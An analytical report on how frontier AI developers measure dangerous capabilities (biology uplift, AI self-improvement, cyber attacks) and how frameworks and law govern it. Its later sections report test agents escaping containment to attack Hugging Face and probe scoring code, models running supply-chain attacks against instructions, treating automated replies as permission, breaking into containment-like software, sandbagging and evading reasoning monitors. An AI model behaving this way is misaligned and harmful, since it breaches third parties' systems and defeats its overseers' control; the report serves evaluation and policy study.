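The effect may be small because laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better models may not help novices much more than the 2025 models did.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which required participants to make a choice on a computer before they began the practical work. Of the 60 people who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right materials. But many had requested several alternatives, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the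 60 used the wrong materials in their final attempt. Another four used the wrong method.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate in the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% (12 of 56) that the original coding implied. If the other 31 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choice may also have been the most able in the laboratory, and the 31 would still have had to complete the other core tasks.

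Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. This would raise the proportion of usable answers in the chain, as in the invented example where uplift rose from 7 points to 20. They expect that future trials could find more uplift in people, but the evidence so far is only that models give better answers.

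Developers can extend automated tests to more of the chain. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that earlier tests relied on images and charts selected for scientific papers, and so may have missed the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A novice's failed experiment is more likely to resemble the new tasks. But such a test still can't show whether the novice would follow the model's advice correctly.

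Only a trial with people can measure how much a model helps them, and trials take too long to inform most releases. For example, Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, but its results didn't appear until 18 February 2026. GovAI proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether automated tests still predict what people can do. Developers would use the tests for each release and adjust the thresholds after each trial. GovAI also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's precaution.

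### Help for experts

The Critical threshold in biology is partly about help for experts. OpenAI currently uses four tests for it, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. OpenAI found Astra below the indicative threshold on all four. On one, Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly what Sol had scored, against a threshold of 0.600. On another, a helpful-only version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

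OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It based the thresholds for three of the tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests concern only biological design, so low scores are evidence about only one of the five obstacles in OpenAI's threat modelling. The other four include coming up with the idea and automating the laboratory work.

A model's solo score may overstate how much it helps novices, who often did worse than the model alone in the study by Zhang and colleagues. For experts, the score may also understate the help, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and combine the model's suggestions with knowledge the model lacks. A model that fails a design test could still be valuable to somebody who can finish the design. GovAI recommends that researchers begin piloting studies of expert uplift now, and expects many of the trials that important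 threat models require to be substantially harder to design and run than the novice study.

### An assistant for every AI researcher

OpenAI's other threshold about help given to people concerns its own researchers. A model is High in AI self-improvement if it helps them as much as giving each one a mid-career engineering assistant would, compared with 2024.

To apply the High threshold, somebody has to work out how much such an assistant is worth. Suppose a researcher's project takes 100 hours, 40 of them engineering. A human assistant who took over all the engineering and did it at the same time would let the researcher finish in 60 hours, about 1.7 times as fast. A model that made the engineering five times as fast, with the researcher still supervising it, would reduce those 40 hours to eight. The project would take 68 hours, about 1.5 times as fast. The general formula is

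speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the time that the model affects and s is how much faster it makes that share. Here f is 0.4 and s is 5.

In this example, a model that does engineering five times as fast as a person would still fall short of High. If engineering took only 20 of the 100 hours, the assistant would provide a speed-up of just 1.25 times. The numerical meaning of the threshold therefore depends on how researchers divide their time, which varies from person to person.

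By the same formula, even an infinitely fast model can't achieve the fivefold speed-up at Critical unless it affects at least 80% of the total time the work takes, including time spent waiting for experiments to run. A shortage of chips could therefore keep a company below Critical even if it is well past High.

Capability measurements should also account for a developer's ability to run many copies of the model at once, around the clock. A model that is less reliable than a mid-career engineer might have the same impact if it tried ten approaches to every problem and a test showed which one worked.

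### The problem of a 2024 baseline

Comparing each model with a fixed 2024 baseline captures the total improvement since then. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, it could release a long series of small improvements without any of them looking significant.

But the baseline becomes harder to observe every year. In biology, researchers can approximate the tools of 2021 by blocking AI models, as Active Site did, although four people in its internet group still reported using them occasionally. At an AI company, researchers have reorganised their work around AI. If OpenAI took the tools away for a month, the measured uplift would probably be too large, because the staff would do worse than they did in 2024. They would have lost some old habits and taken on projects that assume AI help.

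The staff and the work have also changed. Anyone who joined OpenAI after 2024 has no 2024 baseline of their own. Research on larger models may be harder, so people could be more capable yet make only the same progress. Research may also be easier because the company has more chips, and gains from the hardware would then be wrongly attributed to the model.

OpenAI could randomly assign similar research tasks to be done either with current models or with only the tools of 2024. This would measure the uplift on those tasks today, but not the company-wide effect. OpenAI would also have to choose tasks that people can reasonably attempt without current models, which would exclude the ones where AI has changed the work most.

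Asking staff how much faster they work is easier, but the novice trial suggests that their answers may be unreliable. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, although they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the internet group. Experienced researchers may judge better than novices, but they too have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

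### What OpenAI found in Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High in AI self-improvement. It used five automated tests, after dropping one older test that was becoming saturated and another with problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

The test closest to daily research contains 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which originally took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), which OpenAI says is meaningfully better than Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. The other tests involve writing low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving existing models with further training, and solving machine-learning competition problems. Astra outperformed Sol at training the small model, but OpenAI cautions that this does not show it can design and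 run training at the frontier.

Even if a model scored above the thresholds, evaluators would still have to assume much of the chain. Someone has already identified and solved every bug in the first test, so a grader knows what a correct answer looks like. In ordinary research, staff must decide which odd results are bugs, give the model access to the relevant code and check its explanation. A model that finds 78% of bugs but sends people after false ones in the remaining cases could save much less time than its score suggests, though it could save more if staff can discard a wrong explanation in a minute.

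METR's judgment that Sol did not reach Critical is little evidence about whether it reached High, because a model could fall far short of Critical and still help every researcher as much as an assistant would.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in its biology and self-improvement decisions. In biology, Astra had passed most of the tests, and OpenAI assumed the worst about what novices could do with it. In self-improvement, OpenAI accepted a score below the threshold as grounds for a lower rating, although it describes all its capability results as lower bounds. With more attempts or a better scaffold, Astra might have solved a few more bugs, each of which would have added 2.4 percentage points to its score.

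A High rating in self-improvement would have changed little in practice for Astra, because its ratings in biology and cybersecurity already required the same security controls. The rating is mainly useful as a warning that models may be approaching Critical. If OpenAI recognises late that a model has reached High, because nobody can reconstruct how its researchers worked in 2024, it will have less time to prepare safeguards for Critical.

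## How is capability measured when the threshold concerns what the model does alone?

In cybersecurity, evaluators have to assume less about people than in biology or AI research. An attack takes place on computers, so a model can attempt all of it in a test, without a novice who might misread its advice. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations. It rates a model Critical if the model can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. (A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the easy ways in.)

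Neither condition involves a human attacker, so in principle a developer can test for both directly. But the most direct test would be a real attack on somebody's systems, so evaluators have to rely on substitutes.

### A ladder of tests

The substitutes fall into four kinds, which come closer to a real attack and cost more at each step.

| Test | The model's task | What failure suggests | What success doesn't show |
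|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenges | Break into a small practice system with a planted flaw | The model probably can't automate a whole operation, so it is probably below High | That it can attack a real company |
| Exploit development | Turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack | It probably can't exploit unknown flaws in similar software either | That it can find flaws by itself |
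| Simulated networks | Carry an attack through many machines to a set goal | It probably can't take over a comparable real network alone | That it would get past people who are watching |
| Real software under supervision | Find and exploit unknown flaws in current products, in a laboratory | Very little, because experts can try only a few products | How often it would succeed elsewhere |

Failure on a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the evaluators elicited the model well and it was trying. When both conditions hold, isolated challenges are the best way to rule a capability out. Evaluators can run them hundreds of times, and a model that can't solve them with good tools is unlikely to complete an attack made up of many such steps. Tests on real software are better for showing that a capability exists, since one working exploit for a current product shows that the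 model can exploit that product.

### From 27% to Critical in thirteen months

OpenAI did not report the token budget or scaffold behind the capture-the-flag scores of GPT-5 (27%, August 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (76%, November 2025), so better elicitation may account for some of the 49-point gain.

AISI's hacking tests give a rough check on how much of the gain the token budget could explain. In those tests, raising the budget from ten million to 50 million tokens added about 3.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, adding 49 points would take a budget about 19,000 times larger. The tasks and models differ, but the budget alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The scaffold could explain more of it, but measuring how much would require rerunning both models in the same scaffold.

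OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. By September it had retired both tests it used for the High threshold, its internal capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated. Models had once failed most attempts at the capture-the-flag challenges, but about a year later the challenges could no longer rule out High capability.

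OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had seen only a few days of new results at that point. The Critical rating followed on 1 September.

### The evidence on Astra

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the later fix, and has five attempts to use the flaw to take control of the program. The flaw counts as fully solved if any attempt succeeds completely. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

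OpenAI warns that Astra's training may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks, which it can't have done from memory.

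Other tests show a similar difference between the two models. Irregular, a security company that also works with AISI, ran the last two tests in the table.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs behave without their source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking into software like that used in OpenAI's own internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
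| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had web access and up to 64 subagents.

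Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released product's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

These results meet much of the first Critical condition, but not clearly all of it. The condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two such cases in any detail. Irregular's tests covered many more products, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes newly discovered flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including a memory flaw in a popular database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier.

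The two sets of experts may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's larger set-up may have drawn out more of Astra's ability. The published material doesn't show which. The Astra card gives indicative thresholds for the biology tests but none for the cyber tests, so outsiders can't see how far above the threshold OpenAI judged Astra to be. OpenAI based the rating on the evidence as a whole, as the framework allows. Caution seems the right response to the remaining doubt, given two working attacks on current products.

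### What the British ranges add

Finding a flaw in a browser is only one part of an attack. AISI tests the rest with cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. News reports give different success rates for the same model because AISI has tested successive versions and repeated some evaluations.

| Model and evaluation | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system |
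|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first evaluation | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The first row comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and the May figures from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts per model are too few to distinguish two successes from three, and even the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower column better illustrates how to interpret a failure. The earlier Mythos Preview failed there, and the newer version succeeded. AISI cautioned at the time of the failure that the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial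 equipment.

AISI notes that such ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, protected by encrypted traffic and automated security software. The designers did not deliberately build in an attack route. The models had one objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research network, and they received no login credentials.

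On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. An unrelated fault cut its other run short. Sol failed every time. Twelve straight successes imply a true success rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

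GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The criminal group in the file-server example, which has $50,000, could pay for almost 300 median runs of the newer model if it could get a version without safeguards.

This is the best public evidence on the second Critical condition, although it came three months after OpenAI's decision. The models had only a goal, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

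The target was still easier to attack than a well-run company. A set-up error gave the models access to internal systems when they should have had to gain it themselves. Nobody was watching for intruders, which matters in an attack that typically takes 15 hours or more. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. However, AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

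Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026). Stricter safeguards are a good reason not to expect a wave of such attacks through ChatGPT, but they don't affect the capability rating, which concerns the model without safeguards.

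### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The framework requires a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to revise it by then. When Astra reached that level, the framework was unchanged and the halt was partial:

- After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.
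- On 7 August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Work that met them could continue.
- On 28 August, it restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra.
- On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release, which followed two days later.

OpenAI maintains that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It had encrypted the model's weights, isolated its test environments and begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools. If those measures met a Critical standard, the halt requirement no longer applied by 1 September.

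But the case for a full halt is stronger if we count from 7 August. In biology, OpenAI treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Under the same rule here, it would have had to stop all development of Astra until it had worked out the safeguards, and it did not stop. It also never published a general standard for Critical safeguards. Its announcement sets two goals, preventing misuse and rapidly containing the model's own harmful actions, and lists what OpenAI did for one model.

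OpenAI did slow down, which was presumably the point of the commitment. But it was able to replace "halt" with "pause what isn't yet secure" after the fact, so it kept a good deal of discretion that the written rule appeared to remove.

### Is Astra safe to leave alone?

OpenAI could release a Critical model only with sufficient safeguards against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's alignment, meaning its disposition to stay within its instructions, and uses monitoring as a second layer.

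OpenAI's main evidence was a honeypot test based on the Hugging Face attack. Each model worked on very hard or impossible exploit-writing tasks, with an unauthorised but tempting shortcut through the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, questions whether Astra is better aligned or only better at passing alignment tests. OpenAI's own results partly support this doubt, since Astra's reasoning in the honeypot test often considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* mostly accepts the Critical rating, but argues that some of Astra's apparently better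 behaviour may be a warning sign.

AISI's test of Astra before its release gave the opposite result to the honeypot test. The models had to solve a difficult security challenge in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, found OpenAI's contrast between a careful Astra and its predecessor "unintentionally comical".

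The Astra card reports much lower figures for the same behaviour: 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention the internet, and two of 500, or 0.4%, when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 29.2% must come from a different set of runs. That figure would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs, and Sol's 6.3% would fit three in 48, but Help Net Security gives no count. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models or instructions within one set. In the Astra card's samples, the clearer instruction made the attacks about 30 times rarer.

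Astra may thus keep to limits that somebody has stated but ignore ones that a person would take for granted, which would explain why the two tests seem to conflict. It often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply instructed it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably had not written the reply.

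Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. AISI is cautious about this explanation because, in earlier incidents, other developers' models attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

### When the test itself became dangerous

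In July 2026, agents with reduced refusals broke out of OpenAI's test environment while working on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks, and attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

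OpenAI later tested the production safeguards it had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. The test was therefore more dangerous than the product, because measuring a model's full capability means removing the safeguards that apply to its users.

Other recommended practices add to the danger. Tools let a model act, a large token budget lets it act for longer, and many attempts give it more chances to go wrong. Evaluators also need very hard tasks to find the limit of a model's ability, and the incentive to cheat is strongest on tasks the model can't solve honestly.

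Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own security evaluations. A configuration error had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet. The evaluations went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), so a fault of this kind can go unnoticed for months.

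AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs (8%). Across these runs it counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol, which was running with its cyber classifiers off.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to get a project's maintainer to accept its code, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog. As far as AISI knows, none of the actions caused harm. A commentator in IT Brief UK was not reassured, because the attack was stopped by a person who spotted the bad code, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a stronger agent. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Constellation Research's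 *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* (2026) reports that AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

At these rates, good measurement requires enough runs that unsanctioned action is likely during testing. Ruling out a 5% success rate on one challenge takes 59 runs. If 8% of runs lead to unsanctioned action, there is a more than 99% chance that those 59 will include at least one such incident. Even at the 0.4% rate that Astra showed under explicit instructions, a developer that ran 10,000 tests without effective containment should expect about 40 incidents.

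### Isolation and realism

The obvious remedy is to cut the test environment off from the internet, and evaluators have begun to do this. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout, AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and Irregular tested Astra without public internet access. On 1 October, AISI described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

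Isolating a model from the internet makes its failures harder to interpret. Real attackers look up documentation, download tools and study their target's public systems, so a model that fails offline might have succeeded with a connection. Zero Energy did not have this problem, because the Astra models succeeded offline. If a model fails a future test, evaluators could rerun part of it with local copies of the documentation and tools the model tried to reach. This would reduce the doubt, although evaluators would have to guess in advance what an attacker would want.

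A simulated internet preserves more of the real situation. In AISI's supply-chain test, other language models generated the replies of websites and developers, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. Astra sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation, which matters less for measuring capability than for measuring propensity.

Supervised tests on real software come closest to an actual attack. OpenAI's experts watched Astra while it used the web. This kind of supervision is practical for two targets over a few days, but not for thousands of runs. Automated monitoring could cover more runs, but Astra can sometimes evade monitors that are given only its reasoning. In the honeypot test, monitors that were also given its actions detected every attack.

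The model may also be able to break into the software that contains it. The 22 targets that resemble software in OpenAI's internal systems include programs of the kind that confine a model during a test, and Astra broke into ten of them. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on any of these alone, because containers, operating systems and virtual machines add further layers. Still, evaluators can no longer assume that containment will hold, and should attack their own test environment before they put a stronger model inside it.

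The best compromise is probably to run large numbers of tests offline and allow internet access only in a few closely supervised ones. Developers would then have to accept weaker evidence that a capability is absent, and apply the stronger safeguards when an offline failure leaves real doubt. For a model already rated Critical, the framework has no higher level, so further elicitation can't change the rating. It can still show what the safeguards have to withstand, but that benefit has to justify running the most capable model with its protections removed.

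## What do other developers and the law require, and can outsiders check it?

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators testing a model should match the effort of the adversary in the threat model. Several other developers promise less on this point or word it more loosely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that regulators in California, New York and the European Union built on such voluntary documents, so the developers' wording affects more than their own models.

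### What the developers promise

Two of OpenAI's main competitors revised their rules in 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. The table compares their evaluation rules with OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose resources must testers match? | Those of the adversary in the threat model | No specific rule | Those behind the systems people will probably build with the model |
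| Must they fine-tune? | If attackers could, for instance because the weights will be public | No specific rule | Not named among the methods |
| Must they remove refusals? | Yes, almost entirely | No specific rule | Not named among the methods |
| When do they repeat the work? | For every frontier release and every major change in how people can use a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, and extra analysis for significantly more capable models | Before a new model's first outside release, then after gains that could undermine the earlier conclusion |
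| What margin do they add? | Not published | None fixed | A "safety buffer" of unstated size |
| Who decides? | The chief executive, or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own governance function |

The gaps in Anthropic's column are fairly new. Its first policy, from 2023, had evaluators use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold scaling buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points, so a sixfold increase adds about 7.8. A model that scored 62% against a threshold of 70% would only just have passed.

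In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet justify a precise buffer. Version 2.2, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, still required evaluators to test models without safety training, do at least basic fine-tuning, and consider the scaffolds and expert prompts a realistic attacker would have. Version 3, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped this passage. Anthropic now promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and relies on Risk Reports, which must set out its threat models, test results, safeguards and reasoning.

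The older, stricter rules let Anthropic see when it had fallen short. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 check of its own compliance. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. But one could equally conclude that the rules were working, because they were specific enough to show a three-day delay, and a requirement for "significant effort" would not be.

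Anthropic defends the 2026 rewrite mainly by arguing that one careful company can't make the world safe by pausing while others continue. GovAI adds that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. Both arguments have some merit when applied to commitments to halt development, but much less when applied to elicitation, because a company can measure its own model properly whatever its competitors do.

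Anthropic's new policy is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause doesn't require such approval.

Google DeepMind has moved slightly the other way. Its September 2025 text had evaluators add "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", and the current one adds inference compute to that list but doesn't say how much. The company also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may move the threshold if it judges that the danger is still distant. That makes sense when a test has become too easy to be informative, but outsiders who see neither the old threshold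 nor the new one can't tell whether that was the reason.

To avoid the elicitation gap in AI research, Google DeepMind may treat its own rate of progress as evidence of how much a model can help. It accepts that other people may work harder than its evaluators to draw out a dangerous capability, but it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than its own researchers at speeding up AI research. The rate of progress is a good check on a low test score, although the company still has to work out how much of that progress came from the model rather than from new chips or staff.

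METR found elicitation commitments in seven of the twelve frontier safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. Microsoft's policy had the clearest rule on resources, which was that evaluators should extrapolate to "those available to actors in threat models". They could either fine-tune the model or improve its prompts and scaffold, so a team could comply without changing the weights. Amazon promised "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what its models can do. Google DeepMind has argued that there is always another way to improve performance. If so, no company can keep Amazon's promise literally.

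In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls it a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". When Meta later added a mode in which several agents work on a problem together, it assessed that mode separately. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says the model stayed at the same risk thresholds as before. Other developers of reasoning models could do the same, because assessing only the ordinary mode could miss whatever the extra computation adds.

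### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks to assess how much they commit companies to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying one another. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

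The reviewers acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company may do more or less than its document promises. Their benchmark is also demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. The ranking is out of date because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all replaced the documents in force at the time. The reviewers also complained that outsiders can't tell sensible revision from weakening unless companies log and justify their changes. Anthropic does log its changes, so outsiders can trace what happened to its elicitation rules.

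### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and they can show that they comply by signing its Code of Practice. The Code's appendix on evaluations, which METR reproduces, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must use techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The techniques listed include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools.

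The Code is more specific than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's own rules, and a single short run without tools would be hard to reconcile with it. But "state of the art" refers to what evaluators know how to do, which may not be enough. OpenAI's monitors, for example, missed most of Astra's hidden sandbagging. A developer could use the best available monitor and comply with the Code but still get an unreliable score.

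The Code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI may already have trouble meeting this requirement with Astra, because the top cybersecurity tier in its Frontier Governance Framework closely matches Critical. If Astra has reached that tier, OpenAI appears to need a higher one, which would also give evaluators a reason to keep measuring the model.

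Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The companies make this judgment themselves, but they must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. These clauses let the developer decide how many attempts to make, what token budget to set and whether to fine-tune the model.

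According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law can reward vague frameworks, because a promise of "appropriate" effort is much harder to break than a promise of 59 attempts at every hacking challenge. Skipping tests could also save a developer more than the fine. Ruling out rare successes on AISI's hacking challenges would cost about $560,000, so skipping two such exercises could save more than the maximum fine for one violation.

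Anthropic addresses the California law in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping the two documents separate allows the voluntary policy to be more ambitious than the legal one, but readers have to check which document contains a promise before assuming that a regulator could enforce it.

Legal enforcement has hardly addressed capability elicitation. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court could decide whether the company lost control of its models and never consider whether it had measured their abilities properly.

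### Can a reader tell how hard the evaluator tried?

Most readers learn about a model's dangerous capabilities from its system card, the document in which the developer describes its tests. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven companies had disclosed about elicitation. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no relevant tests. Google DeepMind and Meta didn't mention the tools and parallel attempts they used or say which version of the model they tested. Anthropic and OpenAI described tools and numbers of attempts for several tests. Both used a helpful-only model, but neither reported fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task itself.

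Even the two most open companies used different scoring rules. On hacking challenges, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and OpenAI if any of 12 did. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt at every challenge would score about 79% by Anthropic's rule and 46% by OpenAI's. For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers, a method that a novice could also use because it doesn't require knowing which answer is right. A reader who compared headline scores without these details could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

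The comparison records only what companies wrote down, so a blank entry may mean that a company did the work and didn't mention it. Practice has also changed since the comparison was made. Within weeks, OpenAI published an account of its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Meta now publishes full reports, including the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). In July 2026, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) disclosed that the model had reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before Meta applied safeguards, a finding a company might prefer to leave out.

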